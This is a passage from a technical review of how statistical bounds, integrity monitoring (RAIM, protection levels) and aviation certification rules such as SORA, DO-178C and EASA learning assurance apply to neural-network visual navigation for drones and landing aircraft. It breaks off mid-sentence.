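The system then keeps every pose that would place all 11 points inside their discs. Because the score uses the worst point in each image, all the points fall inside their discs with the chosen probability, so the kept poses include the true pose with that probability too. If no pose fits, the estimate is unreliable.

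Aviation researchers are testing similar methods for landing. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, use conformal prediction to enlarge the box that a network draws around a runway. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) converts uncertainty about the positions of the runway's corners into uncertainty about the aircraft's position. It attributes its good calibration partly to the limited variety of approach angles and runway appearance. A drone matching its view to a map over forests and towns would face more variety.

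### Summer data and winter flights

All these guarantees apply only when the new environments come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. A developer who samples 4,000 summer flights gets a guarantee for summer, and sampling 40,000 would not extend it to snow. Even with samples from the whole year, the guarantee covers only the average failure rate, so the rate over snow could be much higher.

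The samples must also be independent. Measurements within a trial are correlated, so *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (2026) states its guarantee per trial rather than per measurement. If each flight likewise counts as one sample, 4,000 images from ten flights give $N = 10$, and the PAC-Bayes bound adds at least 57 percentage points instead of 3.4. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), data from reinforcement learning typically violate the independence assumption.

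A distributionally robust bound allows the new distribution to differ from the training distribution by a limited amount. Majumdar and colleagues measure the difference by the KL divergence and assume that it is at most $B$. If $c$ is the bound on the failure rate under the training distribution, the new failure rate is at most the largest $q$ for which

$$q\ln\frac{q}{c}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-c}\le B.$$

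The researchers tested this with a simulated ground robot whose obstacles had radii 11 centimetres larger on average than in training, which corresponds to a $B$ of about 0.08. With 5,000 training environments, the ordinary bound on the failure rate was 7.0% and the robust bound was 19.7%. The robot failed in about 8.2% of the harder environments. If the researchers had sampled 5,000 of the harder environments instead, the ordinary bound would have been 11.0%, so when developers can collect data from the new surroundings, doing so gives a tighter bound than the robust formula.

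The robust bound increases by a larger factor for a more reliable system. With the same $B$, a bound of 0.1% becomes 3.2%, which is 32 times higher. Developers also have to choose $B$ without knowing the new distribution, whereas in this test the researchers defined both distributions themselves. No finite $B$ can cover a shift from snow-free data to snowy conditions, because the KL divergence is infinite if the new distribution includes conditions that have zero probability in the old one.

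Conformal prediction has the same weakness. Chenni and colleagues calibrated their pose sets on computer-generated images and tested them on real ones. The network made larger errors on the real images, so the discs were too small. In the worst case, 43.5% of the test images produced a set that looked valid but did not contain the true pose.

To fix this, they used an image-translation network to make the generated calibration images look real. The translation is meant to change texture and light but not the satellite's position, so that the known poses remain correct. This reduced undetected failures to at most 3.3% of images. It also restored the promised coverage for permitted miss rates of 10% and above, but a safety case would need a much lower miss rate.

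A drone developer could try the same with seasons by making summer images with known positions look snowy. The translation network would need real winter images for training, but their positions wouldn't have to be known. But snow hides kerbs and paths, and if the translated images still showed them, the calibration would be too optimistic.

### Guarantees for rare failures

The policies in these drone experiments fail far too often for routine flights. Farid, Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that their approach, like other statistical approaches, struggles to give meaningful guarantees for a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Such a policy fails only about ten times in 10,000 environments, whereas their policy for flying among random obstacles failed about 2,500 times. Collecting 2,500 failures from the more reliable policy would take about 2.5 million environments.

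Even a guarantee for the policy itself requires many environments. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 6.6 million environments without a failure under the square-root formula, even with a KL of 0, and about 20,500 under the tighter formula. Testing a finished policy in fresh environments takes only about 4,600 by the simple binomial bound. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when environments are scarce and developers cannot set some aside for testing. If a simulator can easily produce new ones, a separate test gives a stronger guarantee.

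Some recent work uses the bounds mainly to train better policies. *PAC-DP* (2026) trains diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. These policies succeeded more often than standard diffusion policies in manipulation tasks, including on a real robot, and the advantage was greatest when there was little training data. This is evidence that the bound helps a policy generalise, but it doesn't show that the bound can certify a very low failure rate.

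Another approach calculates new bounds during operation. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) builds on a controller that samples many possible plans and bounds both their expected cost and the probability that the robot breaks a safety constraint. Each bound covers only a short planning period, so a small permitted risk per plan can add up to a large one over a whole journey.

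## Checking during flight whether a position can be trusted

A drone with a low average failure rate can still calculate a wrong position. Aircraft that navigate by satellite check for such errors in flight with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which tests whether redundant measurements agree. Researchers have adapted RAIM to positions that a neural network helps to calculate from camera images.

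### How redundant measurements reveal a fault

A receiver needs four satellites to calculate a position. According to the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a fifth may reveal that the position has a large error, and a sixth may identify the faulty satellite. The fifth helps because some position always fits four distances, even when one is badly wrong, but usually no position fits all five if one is bad.

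*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter from Stanford University, explains the test with two measurements of a single coordinate. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and one reads 0 metres while the other reads 10. The best estimate is their average, 5 metres. But the difference between the measurements should have a standard deviation of 1.4 metres. Here the difference is 10 metres, about seven times that, so at least one measurement is almost certainly faulty. If both were wrong by the same 10 metres, they would agree and the test would miss the error.

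### The residual test on a runway

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a landing aircraft. A network finds the four corners of the runway in the camera image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. Software calculates the aircraft's pose from the corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from that pose. The residuals are the differences between the expected corners and the network's corners, measured in standard deviations.

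Four corners supply eight numbers, because each has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The pose has six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If the network's errors are Gaussian and independent, with the stated standard deviations, the sum $T$ of the squared residuals follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which

$$P(T>t)=e^{-t/2}.$$

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires a threshold of $-2\ln 0.001=13.8$. At 30 images per second, that rate produces a false alarm every 33 seconds on average. Lowering the rate to 1 in 100,000 raises the threshold to 23.0 and reduces false alarms to about one an hour.

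In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No pose fits both ends of such a runway, so the residuals were large and the test rejected the image. When the researchers added the same error to the predictions for all their validation images, the residuals were clearly larger than without it. This is good evidence that the test catches large errors of this kind, but it does not show how often the test would catch smaller ones.

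The test also relies on the network's predicted standard deviations. Valentin and colleagues found that these would have to be about 20% larger to match the errors on their validation images. If the true errors are 20% larger than predicted, a threshold of 13.8 produces about eight false alarms per 1,000 images instead of one. Standard deviations that are too large reduce false alarms but let larger faults pass.

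### Faults that leave no residual

Some errors in the corners look exactly like a change of pose. Let $H$ describe how the corners move in the image when the pose changes slightly, $v$ the noise and $f$ the fault, all in standard deviations. The residuals are then

$$r=(I-HH^{\dagger})(v+f),$$

where $HH^{\dagger}$ picks out the part of the error that a different pose can explain. The pose estimate absorbs that part, and only the rest remains in the residuals. With four corners, a change of pose can explain six of the eight dimensions. A fault that is equally likely to point in any direction therefore leaves, on average, only a quarter of its squared size in the residuals.

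Suppose the network places all four corners 13 pixels too far to the right. This looks almost the same as the view from an aircraft turned slightly to the left, so the software calculates a wrong heading with residuals near zero. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect a fault if all the corner errors are perfectly correlated.

Satellites can fail in this way too. *Advanced RAIM* calls faults that affect many satellites of one system at once "wide faults", and reports two cases in Russia's GLONASS. In one, a change of clock reference left the satellites split between two references.

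Four corners are also too few to identify which one is faulty. Removing any one leaves six coordinates for six unknowns, so a pose fits the remaining corners exactly even if the faulty one is among them, and the system has to discard the whole image. More measurements help, but *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) warns that when reflections disturb several satellite signals at once, excluding signals one by one can remove a good measurement instead of a faulty one.

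### Alert limits and protection levels

The test can miss a fault, so aviation also requires a bound on the position error. The alert limit is the largest position error an operation can tolerate. If the error exceeds this limit without a timely alarm, the position is called hazardous misleading information. The probability of this happening is called the integrity risk.

The actual position error is unknown during flight, so the system computes a protection level, an error bound that holds with a stated probability even under undetected faults. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system reports that it is unavailable.

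Suppose the alert limit is 40 metres and the protection level is 25 metres. An error of 10 metres is harmless. An error of 30 metres is what Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) calls misleading information, because it exceeds the protection level but not the alert limit. An error of 50 metres is hazardous. If the protection level rises to 45 metres, the system becomes unavailable even if the error is only 2 metres.

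For LPV-200, a type of satellite-guided landing approach, *Advanced RAIM* gives alert limits of 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally, with an integrity risk of at most 2 in 10 million per approach. The pilot must receive a warning within six seconds, according to ARAIM TSG's *ARAIM milestone 2 report*. The vertical error must also stay below 4 metres 95% of the time, but this accuracy requirement does not limit the errors in the other 5%.

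LSVL decides that its search has converged when its belief spread is narrow. Such a spread covers only the errors that the filter's model allows for, so it is not a protection level.

### Deriving a protection level for camera images

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, derive such a bound for the runway case. Without limits on possible faults, the bound would be infinite, since a fault that looks like a change of pose can shift the position by any distance without leaving a residual. The researchers therefore list fault hypotheses. Under $H_0$ no corner is faulty, and under $H_S$ the corners in the set $S$ are. For one coordinate $x$ with estimate $\hat x$, the protection level is the smallest $\ell$ for which

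$$\sum_S P(H_S)\,P\bigl(|\hat x-x|>\ell \text{ and } \lVert r\rVert<\tau \mid H_S\bigr)\le I.$$

The sum includes $H_0$. $I$ is the permitted integrity risk, and $\tau$ is the square root of the test's threshold.

Bruvik and colleagues set $I$ at 1 in 100,000 and split it equally between ordinary noise and faults. For noise, they need a bound that a Gaussian error exceeds only 5 times in a million, which is $k=4.56$ standard deviations.

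They assume that the network misplaces each corner with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so one of the four is wrong in about 4 images out of 10,000. The test can miss up to 1.25% of these faults and stay within the permitted 5 undetected faults per million images. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it misses 1.25% of faults that contribute $\lambda=7.0$ standard deviations to the residuals, and a smaller share of larger ones.

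For each corner, the researchers then find the direction of error that moves the position most for a given residual. If $g$ is the largest of these ratios and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the position under ordinary noise, the protection level is

$$PL=g\lambda+k\sigma.$$

A fault that contributes less than $\lambda$ to the residuals can move the position by at most $g\lambda$, and the test catches larger faults often enough to stay within the budget. With $\sigma=5$ metres and $g=3$ metres, the protection level is $21+23=44$ metres. This exceeds an alert limit of 40 metres, even though the typical error is only 5 metres.

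### How distance, keypoints and noise change the bound

Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels for a simulated runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with a noise of 1 pixel.

| Distance to runway | Keypoints | Orientation | Along the runway | Sideways and vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | Estimated from the image | Over 700 m | 24–52 m |
| 2 km | 4 | Known from other sensors | Under 140 m | About 2.5 and 6 m |
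| 1 km | 4 | Estimated from the image | Over 400 m | – |
| 1 km | 20 | Estimated from the image | About 32 m | – |
| 1 km | 30 | Estimated from the image | Under 26 m | – |

Distance along the runway is hardest to measure because the aircraft flies straight towards the runway. From 2 kilometres, the near end is about 184 pixels wide in this camera's image, and flying 10 metres closer widens it by less than one pixel.

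Knowing the orientation reduces the protection levels by about a factor of ten, but the calculation treats the orientation as exact. An orientation error of 0.1 degrees would move every corner by about 13 pixels, while the assumed noise is 1 pixel.

Adding keypoints along the runway's edges reduces the protection level. Quadrupling the number of keypoints halves the noise term $k\sigma$ and cuts the fault term $g\lambda$ by almost two thirds. Covering two faults at once requires at least five keypoints. Doubling the pixel noise doubles the protection level.

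With 20 keypoints, the bound along the runway would be within the 40-metre limit for LPV-200. But the integrity risk in these calculations is 50 times what LPV-200 allows, and the results come from simulated noise and an assumed fault rate. They show how many keypoints a landing system might need, but they don't show that an existing network could meet the requirement.

### Calibrating the network's uncertainty

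The calculation's reliability depends on how accurately the network estimates the uncertainty of each keypoint. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, a study led by Airbus researchers, adds small layers to a trained network to predict this uncertainty without changing the keypoints. It then uses separate calibration images to rescale the predicted uncertainty so that it fits the observed errors.

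On photographs of people, large errors were more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. For one network, the share of errors that fell inside the predicted regions was off by an average of 6.0 percentage points with a Gaussian and 0.2 points with a Student-t distribution, which gives large errors a higher probability. The Gaussian fitted well on Airbus's own dataset of more than a million landing images.

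But the researchers checked the fit only for regions meant to contain between 1 and 99% of errors, while the protection level above depends on errors that occur 5 times in a million. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom exceeds 4.56 standard deviations about 0.2% of the time, which is 400 times the allowed rate. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of at most 5 in a million would take about 600,000 independent images with no error larger than the protection level, and images from one landing are not independent.

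The uncertainty of the calculated position was less well calibrated than that of the keypoints. According to the researchers, this is because the calculation assumes that small pixel errors change the position in proportion, which is not true far from the runway, and because it leaves out errors in the camera's calibration. Bruvik and colleagues' protection levels rely on the same proportional approximation and also treat the camera's calibration as exact.

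The Airbus-led study also discards keypoints whose predicted uncertainty is too high. This improved calibration on the landing images, but a system with only four corners has no redundancy left if it discards one, because it must estimate the full pose from the other three.

### Deciding whether to accept a map match

In map matching, small residuals are weak evidence that a position is correct, even though a hundred matched points supply 200 numbers for the same six unknowns, seemingly far more redundancy than a runway offers. The points that RANSAC keeps can be consistent with each other even when they are matched to the wrong street.

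The system therefore needs evidence from outside the match. Trukhina and Vashkelis suggest using odometry, the agreement between roads, buildings and other features, and the margin by which the best candidate beats the next. In their SASGeo framework, the system uses such evidence $E$ to estimate the probability of a false fix, and accepts the fix only if

$$P(\text{false}\mid E)<\frac{C_{\text{missed}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{missed}}},$$

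where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of accepting a false fix and $C_{\text{missed}}$ that of refusing a correct one. If a false fix is 99 times as costly, the system accepts only fixes with less than a 1% chance of being false. The costs should probably change during a flight, because refusing a correct fix does little harm just after another good one but more when odometry has drifted for several minutes.

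A risk-coverage curve shows how risk and coverage change as the acceptance rule becomes stricter. Coverage is the share of fixes that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted fixes that are false. Suppose 5 of 100 fixes are false. Accepting all of them gives 100% coverage and 5% risk. If the system accepts only the 70 fixes with the largest margins and one of those is false, coverage falls to 70% and risk to 1.4%.

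Trukhina and Vashkelis plotted such curves for 220 trials on computer-generated maps. In each trial, the system had to choose among ten places, including deliberate lookalikes. The full method chose correctly in 95.5% of trials, compared with 94.5% for a simpler version that only aligned the map features, so the trials do not show that the extra components help.

The trials show even less about the rule for refusing fixes. The system used only the margin between candidates and did not convert it into a probability. The right place was always among the ten candidates, so the trials did not test the case where refusing matters most, when the drone has left the map. Even 220 accepted fixes without an error would leave a 95% upper limit of 1.4% on the risk that an accepted fix is wrong, so the trials could not have confirmed that this risk was below 1%.

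### The price of a lower integrity risk

A system that rejected every position would have no integrity risk, but it would also have zero availability, which is the share of time in which the system's own checks indicate that it is safe to use. Designers therefore have to balance low integrity risk against high availability.

Accepting more risk increases availability only a little. In the runway example, allowing ten times the integrity risk reduces $k$ from 4.56 to 4.06 and $\lambda$ from 7.0 to 5.9, which shrinks the protection level by 11 to 16%. Halving the pixel noise would halve the protection level at no extra risk.

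Allowing more false alarms is also a poor tradeoff. Raising their rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 reduces the fault term by about a sixth but makes the system reject 100 times as many good images.

Availability also depends on the operation. With a protection level of 30 metres, a drone could cross open farmland where the alert limit is 50 metres, but could not lower a parcel into a garden where the limit is 5 metres. A delivery service therefore needs to know the availability at the destination, because availability over the whole route could be high even if the drone could almost never deliver.

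### When several measurements fail together

Satellite operators can base fault probabilities on years of monitoring. Bruvik and colleagues had no such record for keypoints, so they assumed 1 fault in 10,000 and left measuring the real rate to future work.

The assumption matters because four corners can protect against only one fault at a time. If faults are independent and occur in 1 of 10,000 corners, two or more corners fail together in about 6 of 100 million images, which is negligible. If faults occur in 1 of 100 corners, this happens in about 6 of 10,000 images. That rate alone is 59 times the permitted integrity risk, so no finite protection level would meet the requirement.

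Fog can cause the same problem even when the average fault rate is low. Suppose fog affects one landing in 1,000, and the network misplaces each corner half the time in fog but never otherwise. The average fault rate is then 5 in 10,000. If faults were independent, two or more corners would fail together in 1.5 images per million. Here they fail together in almost 700 per million, because all the faults occur in fog.

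In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, the landing network failed on several images taken in fog at Charlotte, North Carolina, and its predicted uncertainty did not consistently reflect these failures. Calibration on clear images had not accounted for how large the network's errors could be in fog, and conformal prediction has the same weakness.

A wrong map can also affect many measurements at once. If a survey has the wrong coordinates, all the ground points shift together and the match still looks perfect. An outdated map can likewise make successive images match best at the same wrong place.

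A sensor unaffected by the cause of a position error can sometimes reveal the error. In fog, for instance, a radar altimeter can show that the terrain below does not match the estimated position, but this check does not work over flat ground.

*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a paper on vehicles in road tunnels, warns against calling an error bound a protection level before tests have shown how often it holds, especially when camera errors are correlated and non-Gaussian. By that standard, the bounds for runway images can't yet be called protection levels.

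### What the drone does after refusing a fix

Rejecting one map fix rarely causes trouble. *NGPS* (2026), a system for drones flying at altitudes of 60 to 150 metres, combines one or two map fixes with 10 to 20 odometry updates each second. If a drone flying at 10 metres per second receives one fix per second and rejects ten in a row, it covers 100 metres on odometry alone. If the odometry drifts by 1% of the distance travelled, the position error grows by about 1 metre.

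The protection level grows faster than the typical error. Suppose the protection level was 15 metres at the last fix, the alert limit is 40 metres, and odometry error has a standard deviation of 1% of the distance flown. If the protection level grows by 4.56 standard deviations of that error, it reaches the alert limit after about 550 metres, or 55 seconds at 10 metres per second. If it grew by only one standard deviation, the drone would continue for more than four minutes.

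*Beyond Dead Reckoning* proposes three operating states that would also suit a drone:

| State | Condition | Possible response of a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Protection level within the alert limit, checks passed | Accept fixes and continue |
| Degraded | Protection level too high, or too little to measure from | Slow down, keep further from obstacles, look for better fixes |
| Fallback | Wrong identity or timing, or an invalid error bound | Stop using the position and end the mission safely |

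A drone may not need to change course to get a better position fix. Gao and colleagues tested four additions to their particle filter, including detours towards more distinctive terrain when the drone's position stayed uncertain. None improved the success rate on either of their two sets of maps, and several made flights less efficient. In these tests, the drone usually passed enough distinctive places on the way to its goal, or the map was too outdated for a detour to help. The result could be different where a short detour leads from bare fields to a village.

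A drone can also switch to an operation with a larger alert limit, for example by climbing away from trees and buildings, which often makes matching easier too. If the protection level is still too high, the drone can use its obstacle sensors to find a clear place to land, which does not require an absolute position. The operator should decide before the flight how long the drone may search before landing, because the jamming may also cut its radio link.

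## Certification rules and the evidence they ask for

Certification rules allow a visual navigation system to fail less often when a failure would do more harm. A false fix over open farmland may delay a drone by a few minutes, while one during an airliner's landing could kill everyone on board.

### Failure targets for large aircraft

For large aeroplanes, EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sort failures by severity and set a maximum average probability for each class. The severity also determines the development assurance level, which sets how strictly the manufacturer must develop and check the software.

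| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (guide value) | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

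The rules also prohibit any single failure from being catastrophic, however improbable it is. A neural network that navigates from camera images therefore can't be the only thing that keeps an airliner from hitting the ground.

Certification requirements are less strict for smaller aircraft. A catastrophic failure that requires level A on a large passenger aircraft may require only level C on many light aircraft, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment.

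The targets are averages over all flights, so the failure rate they seem to allow for a backup that matters only during jamming depends on how common jamming is. If jamming affected one landing in 1,000, a network that misled the aircraft on one jammed landing in a million would cause about one failure in a billion landings. But jamming is not a random fault. On the November weekend when 40 to 50% of Arlanda flights had disturbed GPS, averaging over all flights would only have halved the network's failure rate.

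### How SORA treats drones

European authorities use another method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), for drone flights that are too risky for the general rules but don't need full certification. It starts from the operation instead of the aircraft. The operator works out how many people live below the route, how large and fast the drone is, and how likely it is to meet other aircraft. These factors determine one of six levels, SAIL I to VI. In version 2.5, SAIL I corresponds to one loss of control in 10 flight hours, SAIL II to one in 100, and so on up to one in a million at SAIL VI.

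A drone less than 1 metre across that flies at up to 25 metres per second, in airspace with little other traffic, falls under SAIL II over countryside with up to 50 people per square kilometre. Over a town with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, it falls under SAIL IV unless the operator reduces the risk, for example with a parachute. The same drone with the same network therefore has to be 100 times more reliable over the town.

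Under SORA, a drone has lost control if it accepts a false position fix and flies out over a crowd, but not necessarily if it rejects a fix and lands as planned.

The evidence requirements also become stricter at higher SAILs. At the lowest levels, the operator can largely declare that the drone is suitable. At SAIL IV, EASA verifies the design, and at SAIL V and VI the drone needs a type certificate. By the rule of three, showing that a drone meets the SAIL IV rate for loss of control takes about 30,000 flight hours without one, which a fleet could fly. Showing that an airliner meets its target for catastrophic failures would take 3 billion hours.

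### Why tracing code to requirements does not fit a network

Authorities accept evidence of how the manufacturer developed airliner software, usually under the standard DO-178C, rather than requiring 3 billion hours of testing. Engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until each describes a piece of code, and they trace every piece back to a requirement. Tests must then cover the requirements and exercise the code.

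Tracing each line of code to a requirement works for a rule such as "ignore satellite positions while the spoofing alarm is on". An engineer can find the lines that implement the rule, and a line without a requirement is an error. But the individual weights in a neural network have no requirements of their own, and changing one may slightly affect every descriptor the network produces.

Coverage tests also lose their meaning. A network performs nearly the same multiplications for every image, so a single photograph of a summer field can exercise almost all of its code without testing how the network handles snow. DO-178C still fits the program that performs the multiplications, but not the weights.

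Developers often fall back on testing the network with images it has not seen. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that this isn't enough under DO-178C, because testing is only one part of the verification it requires. A good test score also doesn't show whether the network has learned the shape of runways or some accidental feature of the test images.

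### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's approach to certifying machine learning is learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper defines this as the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process and that the model performs as required on new data. The steps form a W instead of the V used for ordinary software, because developers check the model after training and again on the aircraft's computer. For example, a company seeking approval for a network that matches a delivery drone's camera images to a map around Riga would check the trained network, then check it again on the drone's computer.

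The company first describes the conditions of use at two levels. The operational domain covers the whole system, for example daytime deliveries below 120 metres within 10 kilometres of a depot. The operational design domain (ODD) covers the network and has to be more detailed. It would include the camera's angle, the height of the sun, motion blur, snow cover and the age of the map.

Omissions from the ODD are dangerous because it also guides data selection. For this reason, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls the ODD a key part of the developer's argument. If the developer leaves snow out of the ODD, it will collect no snowy images, and later tests will not reveal the gap.

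The data should be complete, covering every relevant combination of conditions, and representative, with common conditions appearing often. These aims conflict. Four seasons, three kinds of light, four kinds of terrain and three altitude bands make 144 combinations, and a representative set of 10,000 images might contain five of snowy forest at dusk, far too few to measure a failure rate. The company needs extra images for such cases and then has to weight the results by how often each case occurs.

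The training and test data also have to come from different places. If images of the same street appear in both, the network can score well by memorizing that street.

During training, the company records the network design, settings, software versions and data so that someone else could repeat it. The company should set the acceptance criteria beforehand, since choosing them afterwards makes almost any network look acceptable.

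During verification, the company then checks whether the network generalises, meaning it performs about as well on new data as on the training data. An error rate of 1% in training and 8% in testing would suggest it had memorised the training images. The company should break the results down by condition and check, partly by formal verification, how much small changes in the image can shift the output.

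The drone's small computer may need a compressed version of the network with rounded weights. Rounding can change which map tile ranks first, so the company has to test this version too, and then test the complete system against its original requirements.

Deciding how much evidence is enough remains the hard part. EASA supervised MLEAP, a two-year project to find concrete methods for learning assurance. The project examined generalisation, data completeness and representativeness, and robustness.

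In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Around Riga, the company could compare map fixes with satellite positions on days without jamming. If the two began to differ after a new housing estate went up, the company would have to update the map or stop flying there. It couldn't let the drone keep learning from its own flights, because the 2024 guidance covers only models that stay frozen after approval.

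### What LARD 2.0 shows about data coverage

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset for landing, shows how much work the ODD and data steps involve. It defines an approach from 6 kilometres to 280 metres before the runway, with the aircraft within 3 degrees of the centreline and between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees above the horizontal, measured from a point on the runway. The team selected 260 busy airports with about 980 runways and generated images from three virtual globes and two flight simulators.

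The positions used as ground truth also needed correction. A public database placed runway corners several metres from their actual locations, and the same corner had different coordinates in different image sources. The researchers had to calibrate each source separately, because an error of a few metres made the labels useless.

Collecting 30 images per runway from each source should have produced about 147,000 images. Around 110,000 remained after the researchers removed faulty ones, such as views from below ground or runways with missing markings. The missing markings were faults in the virtual globes' images, but real runways can also have worn or snow-covered markings, and an ODD has to specify whether the system should handle them.

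The researchers reserved about half the airports for testing. They trained eleven detectors with the same design and settings but different combinations of image sources. The detector trained only on the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average result. This is good evidence that a dataset from a single simulator can be too narrow even if it covers every angle and distance in the ODD.

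Another experiment tested a runway detector at the edge of the ODD. The detector was trained to find only runways inside the limits, but it also found 4,632 of 8,178 runways when the aircraft's position or angle was somewhat outside them. When the researchers included such runways in training, it found 7,808. A network evidently keeps giving answers outside its ODD, so a separate check has to enforce the limits.

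Bougacha and colleagues drew positions evenly from the permitted range, not in proportion to how often aircraft fly there, so the dataset is much better evidence of coverage than of a failure rate. The images show only good weather, and the dataset does not cover fog, rain or night.

### Looking inside a runway network

Valentin and colleagues trained a network on images from four of these sources and tried to show that it relied on the runway itself. The network divided each image into 256 patches and described each patch with 384 numbers. An algorithm then approximated each description as a combination of at most eight of 512 recurring patterns, called atoms.

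If an atom appeared about equally often in all four image sources, they labelled it "content", since it probably represented something real, such as a runway edge. If it appeared mostly in one or two, they labelled it "style", such as the colours of a certain satellite map. They estimated how much the network's last layer relied on atom $j$ by

$$\text{score}_j=\lVert W d_j\rVert\cdot \mathbb{E}\,|x_j|,$$

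where $d_j$ is the atom's direction among the 384 numbers, $W$ contains the last layer's weights and $x_j$ is how strongly the atom appears in a patch. An atom scores high if the layer is sensitive to it and it appears often or strongly.

Content atoms received 82% of the total score. The paper's abstract calls this almost all of the score, which somewhat overstates it, since style received the other 18%. In a version of the network trained from scratch, the content share was 80%, although the mean error was 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4. The score therefore did not show which network was better.

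The labels are also uncertain. The researchers split the atoms at the median, so half of them count as content by definition. They acknowledge that if all four sources share a feature such as clear skies, an atom that responds to it will count as content, but the method should expose accidental features of this kind.

They also built a monitor that checks whether enough useful atoms are present in a new image. It needed only 34 of the 512 atoms. Given one image with a runway and one without, it ranked the image with the runway higher 96% of the time. But an image without a runway is an easy case, and the test does not show whether the monitor would flag an image of a runway in fog when the network had misplaced the runway's corners.

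Valentin and colleagues present the method as a first piece of evidence about a network's internals, and that seems fair. An inspector can look at the patches behind each atom and object to what they show, which nobody can do with raw weights. The method does not yet define what share of content would be enough to approve a network.

### The state of the rules in December 2026

None of the main documents for learned systems in aviation is final. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular fields of aviation.

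The first proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A drone that navigates under jamming without an operator belongs to a higher level, advanced automation. EASA's guidance did not cover that level or reinforcement learning until June 2026, when the agency released a draft third issue of its concept paper. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the draft until 12 August. The earlier guidance therefore excluded the obstacle-avoidance policies trained by reinforcement learning, both for their level of automation and for their training method.

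The rules will need a detailed technical standard that manufacturers can follow. The engineering standards body SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on one since 2019, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. They began with SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which set out what a standard for machine learning would need. EUROCAE released a mature draft for comment in summer 2025.

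The standard's publication date keeps moving back. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026, and EUROCAE's annual report gave the third quarter. As of December 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A collection of use cases and a report on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out plans rather than requirements. The FAA intends to start with lower-risk uses, rely on industry standards where it can, and treat systems that have finished learning differently from those that learn in service. It seems to have issued no general certification rule for trained networks since then. A US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026),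 still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### From Daedalean's trials to approved uses

Much of this framework grew out of work on visual landing. In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean published a study that introduced learning assurance and the W-shaped process, using a landing guidance network as its example. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* describes the result as the first proposed guidelines for the safety of machine learning in aircraft. A second study, in 2021, extended the work with a network that detects other aircraft.

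The FAA then worked with Daedalean on a project closer to jamming. They examined whether a camera system could serve as a backup for landing when GPS fails, and whether the company's learning assurance process could help the FAA write its own policy. The project included test flights, but it was research and did not approve the system for use in service.

No learned visual navigation function seems to have been certified for crewed aircraft since then. In September 2026, EASA still described AI for assisting aircrew as something the industry was exploring. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, can land a light aircraft without a pilot, but it depends on satellite positioning instead of a learned vision system that recognizes the runway.

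Drones with learned vision can fly legally because an authority can approve the operation without certifying the network. In 2020, the FAA allowed North Carolina's transport department to inspect bridges beyond the pilot's sight with drones from Skydio, which use learned vision to avoid obstacles. Such approvals rest largely on limits to where and how the drone flies. They provide little evidence of how often the network fails, and none about whether it could navigate across a country under jamming.

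### Combining a network, a monitor and a second source

A network that gives a false fix once in 1,000 attempts is far from any target for large aircraft. Designers can add a monitor that misses one false fix in 1,000, and a second source of position that wrongly confirms one false fix in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the system accepts a false fix with a probability of

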